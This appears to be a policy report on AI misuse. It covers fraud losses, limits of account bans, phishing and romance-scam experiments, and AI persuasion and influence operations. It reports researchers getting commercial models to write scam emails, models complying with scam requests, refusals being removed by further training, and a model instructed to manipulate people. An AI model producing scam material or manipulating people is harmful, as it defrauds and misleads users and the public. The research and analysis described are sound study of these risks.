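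One model produced a very large number of sexualised images, but no single image came anywhere near a severity threshold. xAI's framework did not cover this kind of abuse, so the company had no reason under it to delay the feature. California's SB 53 had come into force on 1 January, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not include sexualised images.

This case was unusually easy to measure because Grok posted the images publicly from its own account, so outsiders could sample them and knew which model was responsible. Scammers send their messages in private and don't mention which model wrote them, so a fraud problem of the same size could go on for much longer before anyone outside the company noticed.

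### Where account bans stop working

A banned scammer can sign up with another developer. In the earlier example, thirty requests to one developer raised the probability of a scam to 95 per cent. If the scammer instead made ten requests to each of three developers, each developer would put the probability at only 0.6 per cent. The developers could recover the evidence by pooling their data, but that would mean sharing information about many innocent customers.

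Scammers can also divide the work by task, using one service to write the script, another to translate it, and a third to make photographs of a person who doesn't exist. Each company would see an ordinary job, and possibly none would see the request for money, which the scammer can write without help.

Bans also depend on knowing who is using an account. In one hacking case that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. Resellers cause a similar problem, because thousands of people may reach a model through one business account. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, and since November OpenAI has required services that give others direct access to its models to get approval first. The approval requirement may help if OpenAI checks how those services deal with abuse.

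The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban. Users run the model on their own or rented computers, leave out the filters, and never send the developer their requests. Refusals are built into the model itself, but Rescorla explains that a little further training can remove them with hardly any loss of ability. Uncensored versions of popular models are already easy to download. A developer can't withdraw a model once people have copies, so better methods of removing refusals will also work on models that seemed safe at release.

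Rescorla concludes that well-funded attackers will be able to use AI whatever the developers of closed models do. At best, those developers can force attackers to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. This would hinder scammers only a little, because a romance scam does not require the best model. Rescorla therefore recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse, which for fraud would mean focusing on payments, telephone networks and social media accounts.

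Bans still do some good. Many abusers are lazy or unskilled and use whatever is most convenient, like the users who typed their requests to Grok in public. Each ban also delays the operator a little, and an investigation can produce leads for a bank or the police. But a developer that bans a scammer can't assume that it has prevented the scam, and it can't tell from its own records what the scammer did next.

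### How the duties compare with a framework's

If OpenAI's fraud detection missed nine out of ten scammers, the company could still release its next model without violating its usage policy or *Preparedness Framework*.

Catastrophic-risk frameworks also expose developers to more scrutiny than usage policies do, though not always from independent reviewers. The European code requires model reports to cover harmful manipulation, but doesn't require them to cover ordinary fraud. Threat reports are voluntary. The company decides which cases to include, and nobody checks whether they are representative.

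A usage policy mainly binds customers, who can lose their accounts if they break it. SB 53 lets California fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but not one that fails to enforce its usage policy. Other laws may still apply, as they did to xAI and X. But several of the strongest powers in that case came from laws on online platforms, which applied because X is a social network. Those laws might not cover a company that only sells access to a text model, even if its customers' fraud harmed just as many people.

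Developers can still choose to hold back a model over everyday safeguards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Filters are one of the main tools for enforcing a usage policy, so the quality of enforcement can evidently affect a release. However, the Usage Policy did not require the pause and would not prevent Anthropic from ending it early.

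## How much fraud does AI add?

Nobody has measured how much fraud AI adds. Victims reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, including $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI. Scammers would have stolen some of that $893 million without AI, but they probably also used AI on many victims who never noticed it. In experiments, AI has matched skilled people at writing scam emails and may be better than people at winning a stranger's trust, but those experiments did not measure stolen money.

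### The official totals

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Reported losses were 26 per cent higher than in 2024. Investment scams cost victims the most, at $8.6 billion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for the same year, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC's database includes complaints to the FBI, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

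Both totals leave out victims who never complain. The FTC cites research in which 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for this, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. The uncertainty about the total is far larger than the amount anyone has traced to AI.

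British figures come from banks instead of complaints. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts 2025 fraud losses at £1.28 billion, up 4 per cent, in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Scams in which victims sent the money themselves made up £576 million of this, up 19 per cent. The rest came mostly from criminals using stolen card details. A persuasive chatbot is less useful for that kind of fraud, although some of these criminals trick cardholders into revealing security codes.

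### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". In 2025 it applied the label to 22,364 complaints, which accounted for 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the losses. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so it can't yet tell from these figures whether such losses are rising.

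| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
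| Fake jobs and applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The label misses every case in which the victim didn't know AI was involved. An accountant who pays a false invoice after getting an email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the email. People are more likely to suspect AI when they see an odd video or hear a relative's voice asking for money. Victims reported losing over $5 million in 2025 to such "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a loved one in trouble.

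The FBI concludes from the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

The label can also include too much, because a complaint can mention AI even if the scammer never used it. A victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme would naturally mention AI, although the scammer may only have advertised it. Such advertising is common enough that the FTC has brought cases against companies for false claims about how much money their AI products could make. Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the losses under the FBI's label, so even a modest number of these complaints could inflate the total a lot.

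The actual losses to scams that used AI could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million. The figure is also a poor measure of the losses AI caused, which depend on what the scammers would have done without AI.

### Why total losses are not AI losses

AI adds only the part of a loss that would not have happened without it, which is called its marginal risk. A victim's complaint can't show how large that part is, because the complaint looks the same whether AI added all of the loss or none of it.

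AI can do a lot of a fraud gang's work without adding to its victims' losses. If a gang replaces half its writers with a model and steals the same amount as before, its profits rise but the public is no worse off. To measure AI's effect on victims, researchers would need to compare similar gangs with and without AI, or the same gang before and after adopting it, while allowing for other changes.

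Comparing fraud losses across years doesn't show how much AI adds. By the FBI's figures, losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an increase of 145 per cent. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that period, and losses roughly doubled over the next three years. Losses were growing faster before scammers had good chatbots, although AI may have kept the increase going when it would otherwise have slowed.

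Other changes could explain much of the growth. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of all losses reported to the FBI. Reported losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026). AI may help with these scams too, but social media would give scammers access to millions of strangers even without AI.

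One American figure does look like a sign of more convincing scams. The FTC found that losses rose by 25 per cent in 2024 although the number of reports hardly changed, because 38 per cent of people who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Better messages could explain this, but so could a change in who reports, if fewer people who spotted a scam in time reported it.

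British figures make it harder to blame AI for the overall trend. Between 2021 and 2025, losses reported to the FBI tripled, while UK Finance's total fell slightly, from £1.31 billion to £1.28 billion. Scammers can use the same models, in the same language, against both countries. The two sets of figures cover different things, which may explain part of the difference, but British banks have also added defences, such as checking that the name on an account matches the intended recipient.

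The types of scam that grew in Britain don't show how much fraud AI adds either. Cloned voices and fake videos should be most useful to criminals who pose as chief executives, police officers or bank staff, yet British losses to those scams fell in 2025. CEO fraud cost £5.6 million, the least since 2021. Losses to investment and romance scams, which can involve weeks of conversation, reached record highs of £221.5 million and £39.2 million. This could mean that chatbots are helping scammers more than cloned voices are, but it could also reflect the banks' prevention work. UK Finance attributes the falls to that work, and says that bank warnings are less effective when victims trust the person they are paying. Victims can also take years to recognise an investment or romance scam, so many of the cases that banks recorded in 2025 began earlier.

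In the United States, by contrast, losses to all kinds of impostors have nearly tripled since 2020, to $3.5 billion, according to the FTC.

News reports sometimes skip over these difficulties. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* presents the fact that two-thirds of British payment scams began online as a sign of scammers' use of AI. A scam can begin online without AI, and UK Finance's loss figures do not show which scams used it. The report's claims about AI come from a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin. These companies may be right that AI helps criminals personalise and automate their attacks, but they sell fraud-detection technology and so have a commercial interest in the threat.

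A rise in scam attempts may not bring an equal rise in losses. BioCatch recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases across UK Finance's members rose by 7 per cent. The UK Finance figure counts only scams in which victims sent the money themselves. The two figures cover different groups of banks, but they suggest that most of the extra attempts failed.

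Forecasts don't measure AI's contribution either. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, an increase of about 32 per cent a year. That total includes fraud that didn't depend on AI. Losses reported to the FBI would have to grow by 38 per cent a year from their 2025 level to reach $40 billion in 2027. At 2025's growth rate of 26 per cent, they would reach about $33 billion. Even if the forecast is right, cryptocurrency or social media could account for much of the increase.

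### Why investigators often cannot tell

The text of a scam rarely shows whether a person or a model wrote it. Rescorla warns that much malicious AI-generated content can't be reliably detected. A scammer may also edit a model's draft, translate it with another program, or paste two AI-written sentences into an otherwise human conversation. It isn't obvious whether the last case should count as an AI scam.

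Police could learn more from a scammer's computer, but they seldom see one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than 0.05 per cent of the people behind romance-baiting scams are caught. In these scams, criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance before steering the victim towards a fake investment.

The American government also divides the work of countering scams among at least 13 federal agencies, each acting largely on its own, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. To estimate how much fraud AI added, even an investigator who found out which model a gang used would still need to know how much the gang stole before adopting it.

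### Experiments with phishing emails

Researchers can avoid the attribution problem by running the scams themselves. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. Emails that an AI system had researched and written for each recipient got about 54 per cent to click on a link, the same rate as emails written by human experts. A generic phishing email got 12 per cent to click.

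How much AI adds in this experiment depends on what it replaces. It would have lowered costs for a criminal who already employed experts, but not increased clicks. For one who had been sending generic emails, it would have more than quadrupled clicks. Most mass phishing is closer to the generic kind because researching each victim by hand takes too long, so AI's ability to personalise emails quickly is probably more important than the savings on experts.

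A year later, Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two groups in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 of them (11 per cent) clicked a link in at least one. With so few participants, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be between about 6 and 18 per cent.

The researchers had gotten commercial models to write these emails. In one case they told Meta's assistant that the goal was to "scam users for money", and it complied without a warning. The 91 emails from Meta's models produced 8 clicks, the 83 from Grok produced 3, and the 33 from OpenAI's GPT produced none. These numbers are too small to rank the models by persuasiveness.

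In a separate test, the researchers asked each of six models for scam messages 40 times. Four complied at least 70 per cent of the time with one or more styles of request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a better guide to what scammers could get then than to how current models behave.

The study of older people had no group that received emails written by humans, so it can't show whether AI made anyone more likely to click. Other phishing tests give only a rough comparison. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier field experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates, and 13.3 per cent clicked on average. When the email threatened their course registration, 37.3 per cent did. The 11 per cent in the study of older people is not unusually high by comparison, and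 a well-chosen threat can evidently raise the click rate a lot without AI.

Heiding and Lermen point out that their volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. But the researchers also counted anyone who clicked once as "compromised". A real victim usually has to do more, such as enter a password or send a payment, and many people who click would stop there.

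### An AI that makes friends

Gressel and colleagues ran a test that was closer to a long scam. They told 22 participants that they would be chatting with two strangers for a week. One was a human operator, and the other, unknown to the participants, was an AI agent that imitated the way people text.

By the end, the participants trusted the AI more than the human, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. They also complied with 46 per cent of the AI's requests, compared with 18 per cent of those from the human operators. If each person received one request from each partner, about ten people complied with the AI and four with the human.

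This is stronger evidence than the test on older people because every participant talked to both an AI and a human. But the study was very small, and the result depends on how skilled the human operators were. Real scam workers have detailed scripts, quotas and much more practice. The study also covered only the early stages of a scam, making contact and building trust. Agreeing to a new friend's request is much easier than sending that friend $50,000, so the result doesn't mean that scammers would steal two and a half times as much with AI.

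The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. Most of the messages looked harmless on their own, like the messages about golf that OpenAI found, so a developer that relied on such filters would detect very little of this fraud.

### Where scammers use AI

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in large compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking survivors whose bosses had forced them to write to victims, and 30 had held more senior or specialised roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers concluded that scam organisations already use language models widely. They recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so the interviews are evidence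 of how gangs use AI but not of what share of the world's scams involve it.

Gangs use AI at several points in a scam. Some have teams that automate the first messages to strangers and teams that build translation tools based on language models. When a victim insists on a video call, operators sometimes use deepfakes, although others bring in someone who looks like the person they are pretending to be. The fraud networks that OpenAI has described used ChatGPT for similar jobs, including writing scripts and translating.

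The FBI adds that scammers can use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, or fake videos in which celebrities recommend an investment. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using synthetic faces to get past a bank's identity checks when they open accounts. Victims never see this part of the fraud, so it is unlikely to appear in their complaints.

Most of the labour in a scam operation goes into the work that AI does best. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust. The rest were managers and specialists, and senior staff took over when a victim was ready to invest.

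Suppose AI allowed those 260 workers to hold twice as many conversations. To steal twice as much, the gang would also need more people who are lonely and wealthy enough to be worth targeting, and enough senior staff to take their money. It might prefer to keep the same number of conversations and employ 130 fewer workers. Either choice would be profitable, but only holding more conversations would add to the public's losses. Gangs that let AI run the whole operation could remove some of these limits.

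AI also helps potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This estimate compares the number of uses, not the money lost or saved. One scammer's request might produce a script used on a thousand victims, whereas someone who asks about a suspicious text message might never have lost anything. The estimate also depends on OpenAI recognising scammers, who try to look like ordinary customers. Banks also use AI to spot unusual payments, so AI's net effect on losses is smaller than the amount it helps criminals steal.

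### Why there is no reliable range

The official figures, experiments and interviews all indicate that scammers use AI and that it can do much of their work. In the experiments, AI did some of this work at least as well as people. There is much weaker evidence that gangs steal more as a result, and no source separates the thefts added by AI from those that would have happened anyway.

An estimate would need two numbers besides the total. One is the share of losses from scams that used AI. The other is how much AI raised the takings of those scams:

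*losses added by AI = total losses × share involving AI × increase ÷ (1 + increase)*

The last part of the formula removes what the scammers would have stolen without AI. If a gang takes $120 with AI and would have taken $100 without it, AI adds $20, which is a 20 per cent increase and one-sixth of the total.

The table applies the formula to the $20.9 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. The share in the first row comes from the FBI's label, and the other percentages are invented.

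| Share of losses from scams that used AI | AI raises takings by 10% | By 50% | By 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (the FBI's label) | $0.08 billion | $0.30 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 25% | $0.47 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 75% | $1.4 billion | $5.2 billion | $7.8 billion |

The highest result is almost a hundred times the lowest, and the evidence doesn't rule out either. Unreported losses could make every figure in the table several times larger. Presenting the table as a range would be misleading, because nobody has measured how much AI raises a real gang's takings. That number can't be calculated from the experiments, since a higher rate of clicks or compliance does not translate directly into money.

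The most useful evidence would be a gang's financial records from before and after it started using AI. Police may find such records when they raid a scam compound, and managers interviewed by researchers may remember roughly how their takings changed. Developers could help by telling investigators when a gang they had banned started using their models.

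## How much do AI-made persuasion and disinformation change opinions and elections?

In experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot arguing for a political position moves people's views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody has shown that AI changed the result of an election. Both can be true because everyone in an experiment has the conversation, while a campaign has to find voters who are willing to have it. Most influence operations OpenAI has caught reached few people, but a Russian one it disclosed in October 2026 spread widely enough to draw official denials.

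### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to change their mind in a particular direction. A control group had no such conversation. The effect was the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points might mean that average agreement rose from 45 to 55, but it doesn't mean that one person in ten switched sides.

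A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. The researchers also varied how the models worked, to find out what made them persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
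| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies (open-weight models only) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in the later stages of training, so a developer could make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger. This is a problem for rules, such as California's, that use computing power to decide which models need attention.

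The second model in the table also made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could copy the method and avoid a developer's safeguards altogether. But the researchers built their selector from GPT-4o, so their version still depended on OpenAI.

Using personal information to tailor messages made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive they were. Anthropic stopped banning personalised campaign messages in November 2026, and on this evidence the change will matter less than it might seem.

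The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. About 81 per cent of all the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

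The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not persuade more people. An honest chatbot that uses a lot of facts could therefore be about as persuasive as a dishonest one, and rules against deception would not cover the honest one.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting tuned for persuasion would move the average person by 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5. These shifts are far short of OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion. But none of the models studied is newer than May 2025, and later ones may be more persuasive.

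### Conversations about real candidates

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a preference for a candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In the United States, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a model that supported her. In Canada and Poland, people who had opposed the candidate their model supported moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

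These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to the publisher's press release in Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The models sometimes made false claims despite instructions to be truthful. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), these inaccuracies were uneven because models' knowledge varies by subject.

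The smaller American effect may be the most relevant to a heavily contested election. It may have been smaller because, by the autumn of 2024, most Americans had known about Donald Trump for years and had already heard many of the arguments. The experiments did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, chatbots have more influence on opinions about obscure candidates and unfamiliar issues.

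Whether AI adds a new risk depends partly on how persuasive people are without it. In an experiment with 12,988 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested changed views on immigration more than the human alternative did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result given in its title. Even a model that only matched a skilled canvasser would still cost less, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

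### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

A chatbot can change someone's mind with good evidence, which most people would not call manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

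Participants first gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with a model that had a hidden goal. For half of them, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. For the other half, they gave the model its goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

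In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the more manipulative version did no better than the other. It had a clearer advantage in some of the finance and health tests. Overall, the model was most effective on finance and least on health.

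Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned other people or encouraged doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might have appealed to guilt because it was already failing to persuade the person.

The results complicate testing for manipulation before release. A developer can easily count manipulative phrases in a model's answers, but can't tell from the count how many people would change their minds. Test results on one subject also may not hold for another, and participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure.

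*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used 13,590 simulated scenarios to rank six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, so the most manipulative model in one setting could easily be among the least manipulative in another.

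Akbulut and colleagues studied only direct conversations between a model and the person it was meant to influence. Most known influence operations instead use AI to write posts or articles for someone else to spread.

### Why a volunteer is not a voter

People in these experiments signed up for paid studies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could collect the full fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But few voters go looking for a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because it may be hardest to get people into the long, detailed conversations that persuade best.

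The effects also fade. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a lasting change for a nine-minute conversation, but a campaign that persuaded people in September would lose more than half of the benefit by November.

The size of the audience matters at least as much as the strength of the argument. Across a whole electorate, the average shift is roughly:

*share of voters who have the conversation × immediate effect × share of the effect that remains*

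Suppose a chatbot moves people 10 points towards a candidate and a third of that remains on election day. The average preference across the electorate moves by 0.07 points if 2 per cent of voters talk to it, and by 1.7 points if half do. Not all of this shift turns into votes, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still prefers the other candidate.

Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out. Participants in the election experiments talked to a model that supported one side, but real voters also hear from the other candidate, friends and journalists. If both sides had equally good chatbots and reached the same people, neither would gain much. A campaign with better technology or more money could still have an advantage.

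Changing what people say is also easier than changing what they do. In the DeepMind policy studies, people who talked to the model were more likely to agree to sign a petition than people who read the cards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they would donate part of a $3 bonus. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can influence behaviour too. Neither result shows that a chatbot can get someone to vote differently weeks later.

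In one respect, the candidate experiments may understate the danger. Their participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, but covert operators don't give that warning. In a British experiment from July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them. A chatbot posing as an ordinary voter might therefore be more persuasive per conversation than those Lin and colleagues tested, if it could get people to talk to it.

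### How far influence operations spread

OpenAI uses a scale created by Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined the company, to rate the influence operations it finds. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations by how far they spread from the accounts that started them.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | An example, with OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts against American data centres, June 2026 |
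| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Russian promotion of the International Burke Institute, August 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks | Iranian articles under false names, October 2026 |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it | Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
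| 6 | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these |

Few of the operations OpenAI has caught rose above Category 2. None of the first five did, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the posts about data centres had spread meaningfully beyond the operation itself. It rated that operation Category 1, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*. The campaign for the Burke Institute reached only the lower end of Category 3. Most of its posts got few views, although its Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

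An operation that OpenAI calls Stop News shows how little attention AI-made material can get. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had more than four retweets (OpenAI, 2025). Its YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them.

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that went much further. The Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local staff produced much of its published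 research themselves and apparently didn't know who they were working for.

The operators also made fake leaked documents and audio. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The same month, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Peru a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

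AI may have contributed little to this success. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI also warned against believing those reports, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

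The Iranian operation relied more on AI for its writing. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Antoniuk notes that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

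OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, and it concludes from them that operations that get into real media outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. The two October operations reached their audiences through editors and unwitting employees. AI made some of the work easier, but OpenAI thought both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

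Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale lets analysts compare operations without measuring how the targets' behaviour changed. A high rating therefore does not mean that an operation changed anyone's mind. A politician who repeats a story to condemn it helps to spread it, and an official denial may convince more people than the original lie did.

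OpenAI's record also leaves out operations that used other companies' models or that its investigators missed. The low ratings are good evidence that many operations fail, but weaker evidence that none has succeeded unnoticed.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. That January, a political consultant arranged robocalls that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their party's primary, which Biden won easily.

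In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases that WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI, by hiring an impressionist or editing a real video. WIRED's collection is a good guide to how people used deepfakes publicly, but it leaves out private messages and fakes that nobody recognised, and it does not measure the effect on votes.

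Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 was a more direct test of a convincing fake's effect. Days before the vote, a deepfake news report showed Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, withdrawing from the race. Connolly won with about 63 per cent of the vote. The fake did not decide that election, but her margin was too large for the result to show what a similar fake would do in a close one.

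AI became an ordinary tool of campaign advertising in the American midterms of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, had identified 220 AI-generated ones worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 election cycle. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the project considers its estimate "almost certainly" too low because AI is difficult to detect. The comparison with 2024 is uncertain for the same reason.

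Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that most of these advertisements came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Another, aimed at a Republican candidate for governor, showed the candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. Some viewers would have taken such scenes as satire, but others may have believed them, particularly when the advertisement did not disclose that AI had made it.

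Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes AI disinformation as "flooding" voters' feeds, but the $137 million figure measures spending rather than influence. Campaigns would probably have spent much of that money on advertisements anyway. The Democrats' midterm win doesn't show that the advertisements failed, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the AI versions.

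AI companies' safeguards had mixed results before the 2026 US midterms. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

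Foreign operations may also have been harder to spot than in earlier years. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. If fewer people are sharing information, a lack of reported operations is weaker evidence that few took place.

### Does more disinformation matter if nobody reads it?

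In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. The internet already contained far more false material than anyone could read, and people's attention, not the supply, limits how much of it they see. People who read a lot of disinformation tend to already want to believe it, so a hundred times as many false articles would not produce a hundred times as many believers. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise recommend paying more attention to why people want misinformation than to the tools that produce it.

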